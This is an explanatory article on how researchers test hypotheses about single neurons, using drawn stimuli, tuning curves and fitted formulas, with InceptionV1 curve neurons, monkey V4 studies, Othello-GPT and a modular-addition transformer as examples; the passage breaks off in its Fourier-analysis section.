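# Testing claims about single neurons with controlled inputs and interventions

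## Neurons, claims about them, and the three networks tested

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a line of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The result is thousands or billions of weights, with no explanation of what any of them is for. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out that explanation.

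Researchers often describe what a single neuron does, for example that it detects a curve or fires when a certain move becomes legal in a board game. Such a description is a neuron hypothesis. It may concern what makes the neuron fire, what its firing does to the output, or both. Coming up with a plausible hypothesis takes a few minutes of looking at examples, but finding out whether it is true can take months.

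### A neuron worked by hand

A toy network in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is small enough to follow with pencil and paper. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 4. Behind them sit two neurons, and behind those two outputs, one for each class the network can choose. The two neurons compute these weighted sums:

- neuron 1: 2x₁ + x₃
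- neuron 2: −x₁ + x₂ − x₃

The weighted sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The fixed function here is ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Its output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron fires when its activation is above zero. For the input (1, 4, 1), neuron 2 has a pre-activation of −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, so its activation is 2 and it fires. For (1, 1, 1), the pre-activation is −1, so the activation is zero and the neuron does not fire.

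Each neuron then contributes to the two class scores, called logits, through its outgoing weights. Neuron 1 adds its activation to the logit for class 1 and subtracts it from the logit for class 2. Neuron 2 does the reverse, with weights four times as large. If the activations are a₁ and a₂, the logits are a₁ − 4a₂ for class 1 and −a₁ + 4a₂ for class 2. The network chooses the class with the higher logit.

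| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Neuron 1 activation | Neuron 2 pre-activation | Neuron 2 activation | Class 1 logit | Class 2 logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| (1, 4, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | −5 | 5 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | −4 | 0 | 12 | −12 |

A full hypothesis about neuron 2 would be that it fires when x₂ exceeds x₁ + x₃, and that its firing pushes the network towards class 2. Ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution, tests the second half of this hypothesis. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. For the input (1, 4, 1), this moves the logits from −5 and 5 to 3 and −3, which changes the network's choice from class 2 to class 1. For (1, 1, 1), it changes nothing because the activation is already zero. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over a dataset, so that later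 layers still receive a typical value.

Neurons in real networks do the same arithmetic. Every neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, applies ReLU to a weighted combination of the previous layer's activations, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In*, the first essay in a long study of the network. These neurons are harder to interpret because their inputs no longer have names. The inputs are the activations of hundreds of other neurons, whose functions are just as unknown.

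### Where a hypothesis comes from

Most hypotheses about a neuron start from the inputs that activate it most strongly. The simplest way to find them is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly the neuron fired, and look at the highest-ranked ones, called its top-activating examples.

The other common starting point is feature visualization, in which a computer generates an image to activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes starting with random noise, calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifting the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeating. Without further constraints, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that excites the neuron, so researchers add rules that keep the image plausible, for instance by jittering or rotating it slightly between steps. An optimised image contains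 mostly what raised the activation, which is an advantage over a photograph of a dog that also contains grass, a collar and a lead, any of which might be responsible for the firing.

Both methods show little beyond how a neuron behaves at its maximum activation. Neuron 2 in the toy network reaches its maximum of 4 only at the input (0, 4, 0), but it is inactive in the last row of the table, where x₂ is also at its maximum. Someone who saw only (0, 4, 0) could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the neuron detects a high x₂.

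The same thing happens with real neurons. *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron in layer 4a of InceptionV1 whose optimised image shows a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, which looks like the top of a dog's head. Optimising several images at once, with a reward for making them differ, produced some with no eyes and one with edges curving upward. Fur texture was a better description of what the neuron responds to. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

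Photographs sampled from the whole range of a neuron's activations can reveal more than the top-activating ones alone, because the middle of the range may represent something different. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a neuron's activations for one concept form a roughly bell-shaped cluster, and different concepts have clusters with different centres. The paper therefore assigns each concept a band of activation around its average, with a width set in standard deviations, rather than assigning the whole neuron to a concept. For such a neuron, the top-activating examples would show only the concept with the highest activations.

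*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets a stricter standard for the input half of a hypothesis. It defines a neuron as a function from inputs to activations, and a good explanation as an approximation of that function that a person can understand. The explanation has to cover inputs that don't activate the neuron as well as those that do. The paper treats explanations of a neuron's effect on the output separately, since a hypothesis can be right about which inputs activate a neuron and wrong about its effect on the output, or the reverse.

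### Five claims in one sentence

Researchers studying InceptionV1's curve neurons found in 2020 that people who disagreed about the statement "this neuron detects curves" were often disagreeing about different things. The researchers separated the statement into four claims: causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality means that the neuron responds to the curve itself rather than to something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most activate one of these neurons show clocks, so the claim that it detects clocks would explain those photographs about as well. Much of the scepticism about single neurons has come from this problem. Olah and colleagues observe that people lack clear words to distinguish an object detector from a detector of some texture that usually comes with the object.

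Generality means that the neuron responds to the feature in its many variations. A curve detector should fire for wide and tight curves of any colour, on bright and dark backgrounds. A neuron that fired only for thin black arcs on white paper would pass the causality test, because the arcs would cause it to fire, but it would be too selective to be called a curve detector.

Purity is the claim that the neuron responds to only one thing. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things and are called polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that no subtle property common to cats and cars explains this, because the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as distinct things. Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish. One clear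 counterexample refutes it, but no sample of photographs, however large, can rule out a rare second trigger. Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence for the curve neurons and concede that all seven together still leave this possibility open.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. Olah and colleagues arrived at it by following cars through InceptionV1. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars cleanly, using wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in a photograph, so later layers can still tell the two apart, and the network saves a neuron. On this view the thing with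 a clean meaning is often a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, and not any one of them. (The class 1 logit in the toy network, a₁ − 4a₂, reads off a direction in a layer of two neurons.)

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes between two terms that are easy to confuse. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is a theory about how features are stored that would explain it. If a layer of two neurons stored only two features, each as a mixture of both neurons, the neurons would be polysemantic even though the layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

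The family claim is that each curve neuron prefers a curve at one orientation and that together the neurons cover the full circle. The group could have gaps even if a single neuron were a perfect curve detector. It does seem to have been incomplete, since *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve features by looking at directions instead of single neurons.

All four claims concern what makes a neuron fire, or how a set of neurons shares the work of detection. The hypothesis also says that later layers use the neuron as described, which requires a fifth claim. Olah and colleagues include it among their seven lines of evidence as "feature use". The neurons that draw on the curve detectors include detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if later layers use the curve detectors' output as information about curves. This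 fifth claim does not follow from the other four. If the outgoing weights of neuron 2 in the toy network were zero, every statement about when it fires would still be true, but the neuron would have no effect on later layers.

### An image classifier

Three networks have been studied enough to test most of these claims properly. Researchers can know much more about the inputs to some of these networks than to others.

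*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which set a new standard in that year's ImageNet competition. The network sorts photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights and uses ReLU throughout. The layers are convolutional, so the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Layer 3b produces 480 values at each point of a 28 by 28 grid. Researchers in this field conventionally count these as 480 neurons, each with 784 activations per photograph, rather than as several hundred thousand separate neurons. The label 3b:379 refers to neuron 379 in layer 3b.

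The ten curve neurons are in layer 3b. Olah and colleagues describe them as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The network learned only from photographs with class labels such as "Siberian husky", so nothing in its training rewarded detecting curves. The curve neurons suit careful study because curves are simple to draw and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for a researcher to trace the weights back to them. Claims about these neurons are harder to test thoroughly on photographs, because nobody can list all possible photographs and the dataset does not record where its curves are.

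### A network that adds

The second network does not have this problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. The sum starts again from zero whenever it reaches 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The input is a sequence of three symbols (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the output is a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

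The network is a transformer, the design used in modern language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol in its input. Components called attention heads copy information from one symbol's list to another's, and a layer of neurons then processes each list separately. This transformer has one layer, with four attention heads, lists of 128 numbers, and 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It memorised the training pairs early but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100%.

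There are 113 × 113 possible inputs, or 12,769, so a researcher can run every one and record every neuron's activation. Purity can then be checked on all inputs instead of estimated from a sample. The neurons' effect on the output is almost as easy to examine, because the network makes little use of the path that bypasses them, and the logits are therefore close to a weighted sum of the 512 activations. Nanda and colleagues call the table of those weights the neuron-logit map. Each neuron has 113 entries in it, one for each answer, just as neuron 2 in the toy network has a −4 and a +4. Hypotheses about these neurons are formulas in which a neuron's activation rises and falls in waves as the two input numbers change.

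### A network that plays Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player places a disc so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. A move that encloses no opposing discs is illegal, and the game ends when neither player can move.

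Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves in Othello. Its input was only lists of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares a player can fill, and it was not given the rules. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, so training did not reward good play. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained the network without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed about a quarter of all games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorization cannot explain the result.

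Othello-GPT has eight layers of 2,048 neurons each, or about 16,000 neurons in all. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 25 million parameters. The neurons follow the usual GPT design, with a smoothed version of ReLU as the fixed function.

Researchers had to find out how the network represents the board before they could describe what these neurons respond to. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a known variable from a network's internal values. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, never got below a 20% error rate. More flexible probes got down to 1.7%, but stayed near 26% on an untrained network.

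Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or theirs on White's, and no weighted sum can express that kind of either-or. The network had stored the board in a form that linear probes could read, but the earlier probes had used black and white as labels.

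A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg pushed the internal values along the probe's directions, so that a "theirs" disc became a "mine" disc, and compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The average number of mistakes per position fell from 2.7 without the push to 0.1 with it. The network probably doesn't rely only on the board, though, because from around the middle of the game the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Other networks can also form a board from move records alone. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models.

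With the board described this way, a hypothesis about a neuron can be a simple rule. Singh and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires when square C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. These squares lie on a diagonal (rows are numbered from zero), so the pattern makes C0 a legal move. A short program can compute the true board after any sequence of moves, so a researcher can check the rule against as many positions as computing time allows, including those where C0 is legal for another reason.

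## Drawn curves shown to an image network

Researchers can choose the radius and orientation of the curves they draw, whereas photographs don't come labelled with either. Such a drawing is called a synthetic stimulus, and a plot of the neuron's activation against one varied property is called a tuning curve. Both methods come from neuroscience, where researchers used simple shapes to study monkeys' brain cells long before anyone looked for curve neurons in InceptionV1.

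### Shapes made for monkeys

V4 is partway along the pathway that a primate's brain uses to recognise shapes. Cells at the start of the pathway respond to edges at a particular orientation, and cells at the end often respond to whole categories such as faces. To find out what cells in between respond to, Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, recorded from single V4 cells in two rhesus monkeys while showing them shapes on a screen for half a second each.

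The shapes combined sharp corners, outward curves and inward curves in every way the construction rules allowed. With rotations, this gave 366 stimuli, including crescents, teardrops and four-pointed stars. Each part appears in many different shapes. If a cell fires for all the shapes that share a part and not for the rest, it is probably responding to that part.

None of the 109 cells responded to just one type of shape. One cell fired for crescents, triangles, teardrops and stars that had a sharp corner at the bottom left. Someone who didn't notice the shared corner might have called this cell polysemantic. Another cell fired for a shape whose right side curved inwards, but not for an almost identical shape whose right side curved outwards.

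Pasupathy and Connor expressed this pattern as a formula. They described each piece of a shape's outline by its curvature c, which runs from −1 for a sharp inward corner to 1 for a sharp outward one, and by its angular position a around the shape's centre. The predicted response to a shape is

R = k · max [ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

where the maximum runs over all the pieces of the outline. The cell's preferred curvature and position are μ_c and μ_a, the two σ values set how far a piece can stray from them, and k sets the scale. Taking the maximum means that one well-matched piece is enough, whatever the rest of the shape looks like. Across the cells, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.46, and it rose to 0.57 when the formula also included the curvature of the neighbouring pieces. Fitted to two thirds of the shapes, the longer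 formula still predicted responses to the remaining third with a median correlation of 0.48.

Pasupathy and Connor also tested other explanations. For the cell that responded to bottom-left corners, a formula using only the orientation of edges had a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.82 for the longer curvature formula. Cells might also have responded to some shapes only because those shapes covered a sensitive spot in their field of view. To check this, Pasupathy and Connor moved an effective and an ineffective shape to several positions for 33 of the cells, and in every case the shape with the critical part produced the strongest response. They had selected cells that seemed sensitive to complex shapes, so the results don't show how common this tuning is in V4.

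### The same shapes in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed these shapes to AlexNet, an image classifier that predates InceptionV1. They counted 362 distinct images in the set and recorded the responses of 22,096 units. The curvature formula fitted many of these units about as well as it fitted good examples of V4 cells.

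Two controls supported this result. In an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest correlations seen in the trained network. Pospisil and colleagues also shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the formula again. This left 99% of units with correlations below 0.07, a level that 99% had exceeded before the shuffle. The good fits therefore depended on training, and the formula was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary responses.

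A unit can still fit a formula well while responding to something else. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer had a correlation of 0.78 with a formula for sharp corners at the upper left, and the eight shapes that excited it most all had such a corner. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but it no longer responded most strongly to the same shapes. They then searched 50,000 photographs and found that lines at one orientation excited the unit most, while texture running roughly at right angles to those lines suppressed it most. The unit had been responding to the long contours that led up to the point in the shapes with an upper-left corner.

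Other units did better. One in the third layer fitted the formula and, in photographs, responded to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws. In the final layer, the units that best matched the formula responded more than eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best shape, presumably because plain white shapes lack the colour and texture that late layers also use. Drawn stimuli are most informative in early and middle layers, where InceptionV1's curve neurons are.

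### Arcs and corners

Researchers studying curve neurons in 2020 followed the same plan, concentrating on neuron 3b:379. They wrote a program to draw curves of varying orientation and curvature, and plotted the neuron's response to each drawing as a point in a heatmap. Some drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The drawings that activated it most had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualization. The neuron does not need a clock to respond strongly, since a bare arc has no hands or numerals.

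The strong responses form a triangle in the heatmap. For nearly straight curves, only a narrow range of orientations excites the neuron, and the range widens as the curves become tighter. An arc that covers 20 degrees of a circle faces nearly the same direction all along its length, so it has to be turned to almost exactly the right angle to excite the neuron. An arc that covers 120 degrees faces many directions, so at most nearby rotations some part of it will have an orientation that excites the neuron. The range of curve orientations in a shape grows from none in a straight line to all of them in a complete circle.

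Inside the triangle, the response is broken up by thin streaks, which the researchers called wisps, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the curve neurons are fragile, and found the same problem in neurons as early as the network's second layer. Neurons in monkeys' brains seem to respond more smoothly. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, found bell-shaped tuning around the images that most excited each neuron, but the comparison is loose because they varied computer-generated images, not plain arcs. Because of the wisps, the hypothesis can't reliably predict the response to a particular drawing, even though the neuron fires for curves of roughly the right kind. A test with only one drawing per orientation could therefore be misleading.

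Filling in the shapes and changing their colours made little difference, which supports the claim of generality and rules out a neuron tuned only to thin arcs. However, Olah and colleagues report that the curve neurons respond slightly more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour, and also when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody has settled why the lines have this effect, but it may come from wheel spokes and the markings on clock rims, or be a by-product of how the network builds curve neurons.

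Straight edges raised a more serious doubt, because they partly excite 3b:379 within a narrow band of orientations. The neuron might therefore respond to any shape with a line in the right direction. To test this, the researchers drew corners in place of curves. The heatmap showed two lines of activation, one for each side of the corner, where that side aligned with the direction of the preferred curve. Activation was strongest where the two lines met, which is where the whole corner most resembled the curve.

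The researchers then rounded the corners in stages. The maximum activation rose at every stage, and the gap between the two lines gradually filled until the triangle reappeared. Rounding a corner replaces straight line with curve, so a neuron that detected only correctly angled lines should have responded less. They accepted that they could not draw every possible shape and treated corners as a good test case.

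### Turning the curves

The drawings so far concern one neuron. To test whether the ten curve neurons detect the same thing at different orientations, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of them and recorded the responses of all ten. According to Olah and colleagues, as the photograph turns, the neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Plotted together as a joint tuning curve, the responses form overlapping bumps that cover the full circle.

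Rotating a photograph changes the orientation of everything in it but not the objects, colours or materials. A neuron that responded to fur or clocks in general would have kept firing as the photograph turned. The experiment therefore supports the causal claim as well as the family claim, using natural images. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses the curve neurons' orientation as an example of a tuning dimension, a property of the input that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons.

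A radial tuning curve shows similar information for drawn curves but arranges the orientations around a circle, making it compact enough to compare families in different layers. The curve neurons in layer 3a and a still earlier layer also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in 3b do not. The plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to two orientations of curve help fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used the same drawn stimuli to identify directions that cover several more gaps.

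*Curve Circuits* (2021) reused the method to compare the natural curve neurons with hand-built ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies it to curve features in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. That version keeps only the highest activation among the curves drawn at each angle. This gives a clean plot, but it would hide wisps like those in InceptionV1, because one strongly activating curve is enough to fill in an angle.

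### Back to photographs

Few of the inputs to curve neurons are clean arcs. Across the dataset, neuron 3b:379 has an average pre-activation of about −200 and fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. The frequency of activations falls roughly exponentially as their strength increases.

To see what the neuron responds to across this range, one researcher labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The researchers drew a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation, because a random sample would have contained hardly any that activated the neuron strongly.

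| Label | What the image contains | Typical pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | A curve at about the preferred orientation, across most of the image | Strongly positive |
| Imperfect curve | A similar curve that is too flat, broken by an angle or slightly turned | Weakly positive |
| Unrelated | No curve | Around zero |
| Opposing curve | A curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation | Strongly negative |

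The neuron's activation separated the labelled groups well, but the neuron also fired for many images labelled as unrelated. The researchers examined these images using attribution, which divides the neuron's value among its inputs, and found faint curves in many of them. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had started to see afterimages and could no longer be sure which faint curves were real. The researchers suggested that in such cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does. That may be right, but attribution pictures are made from the network's own neurons, so they are weak evidence for deciding between the network and a human labeller. Labels for the same images from a second person who had not seen the activations would have been better evidence.

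The researchers did not summarise the labels with a precision-recall curve, which would show the share of the neuron's firings that are for curves (precision) against the share of all curves for which it fires (recall). They left it out because strong activations are many orders of magnitude rarer than weak ones, so small labelling errors among the weak ones would dominate the result.

Labelling errors can make a neuron's recall look much lower than it is. In an invented example, a million image patches include 100 real curves, and the neuron fires strongly for all of them. It doesn't fire for 890,000 other patches, but a labeller mistakes 1% of those for curves, which adds 8,900 false curves. The neuron then appears to detect only 100 of 9,000 curves, a recall of about 1%, although it missed none of the real ones.

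The decision was reasonable, but it means nobody knows what share of the curves in ordinary photographs 3b:379 misses. Drawn curves help because there is no doubt whether a drawing contains a curve.

The researchers instead estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's expected activation, its average output over the dataset. They multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 1,000 in one case out of 10,000 counts as much as one of 10 in one case out of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total.

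The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Of the study's numbers, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the neuron responds only to curves. The label "unrelated" covers everything without a curve, so we can't tell from it whether some of those images share a second trigger. The best evidence against a second trigger is that the strongest activations were consistently for curves, and that optimised images still showed curves when the researchers rewarded variety. Neither finding rules out a second trigger that produces only weak activations.

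### The tops of cups

Drawings and photographs suggest different descriptions of 4a:406, a neuron in layer 4a, the next layer. When the researchers showed it drawn curves, it looked like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responded, for no clear reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. A cup's circular rim looks like an ellipse from that view, and the outline of an ellipse faces several ways. That could account for the extra angles.

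The researchers decided that 4a:406 is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They also gave it as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be, since 4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes towards objects. Some of the disagreement looks testable with drawings of tilted circles without cups and photographs of cups with their rims hidden, which would help to show whether the neuron depends on the shape or the object.

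Drawn shapes made AlexNet's unit 113 look more sophisticated than it was, whereas they made 4a:406 look simpler. In both cases, the drawings varied only the properties that the researchers had thought of, and photographs revealed what the drawings had left out.

### Whether the curve is the cause

The researchers based their claim of causality mainly on feature visualization and attribution rather than the drawings. Olah and colleagues argue that optimising an image for a curve neuron reliably produces curves, and that this establishes a causal link because everything in the image is there to make the neuron fire more.

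A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so attribution gives each input a share equal to its activation multiplied by its weight. For neuron 2 in the toy network and the input (1, 4, 1), the shares are −1, 4 and −1. The same calculation for 3b:379 estimates how much each neuron in layer 3a contributed. It is not exact because layer 3a connects to the curve neurons through a small intermediate step, and combining the two sets of weights into one ignores a ReLU, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. To make the result readable, the researchers used feature visualization again to picture what the contributing neurons respond to. Reading that picture as a curve depends on feature visualization being trustworthy.

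*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues that feature visualizations, which are images optimised to activate a unit, are often unreliable. The paper first shows that a network can be built to produce false ones. In its example, a unit meant to respond to feathers is added to a network, along with a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimised. The unit copies an existing feather unit for photographs and a doughnut unit for optimised images, so its visualization shows doughnuts. The two kinds of input are easy to tell apart because optimisation starts from random noise. Altering all of InceptionV1's last-layer visualizations in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

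No one tampered with the curve neurons, so Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on the unmodified InceptionV1 matters more here. They compared how the network processed photographs of a class with how it processed the image optimised for that class. Both activated the same final unit, but through the first two thirds of the layers the network processed them about as differently as it processed photographs of unrelated classes.

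Their mathematical argument is more general. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For an arbitrary neural network, this information cannot guarantee a better prediction for a new input than guessing halfway between the two values. It cannot even guarantee a correct judgement about which of the two the new value is closer to, because another network can share the same extremes and behave differently elsewhere. That judgement becomes possible if the function is known to change slowly enough. Judging by the wisps, 3b:379 probably does not.

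*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also points out that the hand-designed rules that make optimised images look plausible may introduce their own biases, so some features of an image may come from those rules rather than from what the neuron responds to.

People don't seem to learn more about what causes a unit to respond from optimised images than from photographs either. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed participants images that strongly excite a unit in InceptionV1. The participants then saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would excite the unit more. They were right 68% of the time after seeing optimised images, 66% to 67% after seeing photographs or other kinds of example, and 60%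 with no examples.

These findings undermine the use of feature visualization as proof. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring what a neuron might do and advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. But the findings don't refute the claim about the curve neurons. The comparison of routes through the network used units in the last layer, whereas 3b:379 is only a few layers from the pixels, and the mathematical result applies to someone who knows only the extremes.

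Drawn curves are better suited than optimised images to confirming a claim about a neuron. They sample the neuron's behaviour between its extremes, nobody optimised them to excite it, and a researcher can change the curve while keeping everything else the same. Like optimised images, though, they don't look like photographs, and a response of 24 standard deviations is a sign that the neuron is far outside its usual range. The rotated photographs help because they keep the natural content while changing the orientation in a controlled way. Together, the drawings and rotated photographs are better evidence of causality than the optimised images.

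### Newer tests with made images

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Maximising the activation cannot reveal this, because the optimised image will leave the suppressing thing out. They propose also searching for the input that minimises the neuron's pre-activation. They use the pre-activation because, after ReLU, an input that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that has no effect.

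The labelled photographs had already shown that 3b:379 is suppressed by curves facing opposite to the ones it prefers, which produced its most negative pre-activations. By Hesse and colleagues' definition, the neuron encodes the absence of these opposing curves. A full description of it should therefore include them as well as the preferred curves.

Researchers still use simple patterns to study simple properties. *IRIS* (2026) measures orientation tuning in vision transformers with striped patches that fade out towards the edges, varying properties such as the angle while holding the contrast fixed. Image generators can now produce test images for more complicated hypotheses, which are harder to draw. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) constructs new images from a proposed description of a neuron and checks whether they activate the neuron.

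Researchers have also applied the same idea back to V4. They can train a network to predict the recorded responses of real neurons, then run experiments on this "digital twin", which can be tested on millions of images without fatigue. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses a digital twin and Pasupathy and Connor's shapes to test whether shape neurons and texture neurons cluster in separate parts of V4.

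Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used photographs and generated pictures instead of the fixed set of shapes. For each of 205 V4 neurons, they ran 1.2 million photographs through a digital twin and selected the 15 that excited the neuron most and the 15 that excited it least. A language model wrote a description of each group from captions of the photographs, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions. For 96.1% of the neurons, pictures made from the description of exciting images drove the predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Randomly chosen photographs did this for about 10% of neurons.

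Pictures meant to suppress the neurons worked almost as well in V4, pushing 97.6% of the neurons below the 5th percentile. They worked for only 56% of neurons in V1, an earlier area that responds to simpler features. Lad and colleagues suggest that what suppresses V1 neurons may be hard to describe in words.

These responses are the digital twin's predictions, so any errors in the twin would carry over to the results. The test is also less strict than the drawn-curve test of 3b:379. An image generated from the description "a curved white object on a dark background" could excite a neuron that needs only the curve, or only the contrast, and the description would pass in either case. Distinguishing these cases still requires images that vary one property at a time.

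## Fitting formulas and rules to a neuron's activations

Drawn curves test a neuron only on the properties that a researcher thought to vary. In the modular-addition network, two numbers below 113 determine the input completely, so tests can cover every property of it. Othello-GPT comes close to this, because a short program can work out the whole board from the list of moves. For both networks, a researcher can state a hypothesis about a neuron as a formula or rule that predicts its activation for any input, then measure how accurate the predictions are.

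The usual measure is variance explained, or R². It compares the errors of the predictions with the errors from always predicting the neuron's average activation:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect formula scores 1, and a formula that does no better than the average scores 0.

### Turning a list of numbers into waves

The formulas for the modular-addition network come from the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. If the list has one number for each value of a from 0 to p − 1, a wave of frequency k completes k cycles along it. Each frequency has a cosine, cos(2πka/p), and a matching sine. When p is odd, any such list equals a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, each multiplied by its own coefficient. For p = 113, that makes 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 coefficients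 for 113 numbers, so the transform loses no information. Frequencies above 56 are redundant because a cosine of frequency 113 − k has the same values as one of frequency k at whole-number values of a.

A coefficient is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the list and the wave, multiplied by 2/p. For example, the seven numbers 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62 are the values of cos(2πa/7). Multiplying them by the cosine of frequency 1, which is the list itself, gives products that add up to 3.5, so the coefficient is 3.5 × 2/7 = 1. Multiplying them by the cosine of frequency 2 gives products that add up to 0, because the list contains only one wave, of frequency 1.

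A cosine and a sine of the same frequency combine into a single shifted wave, r · cos(2πka/p + φ), where r is the wave's height and φ is its phase, or how far it is shifted along the list. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes every neuron's weights in this form.

The activations of one neuron in the modular-addition network form a 113-by-113 table, with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b. The transform writes this table as a sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b, with 12,769 coefficients. It can reproduce any table exactly, even one filled with random numbers, so being able to write a neuron's activations as waves is evidence about the neuron only if a few waves are enough.

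### Formulas for 512 neurons

Nanda and colleagues first applied the transform to the embedding, the table in which the network stores its list of 128 numbers for each input symbol. Only six of the 56 frequencies had any noticeable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The neurons showed the same pattern. For instance, the activation of neuron 0 rises and falls with frequency 42 as either input number changes.

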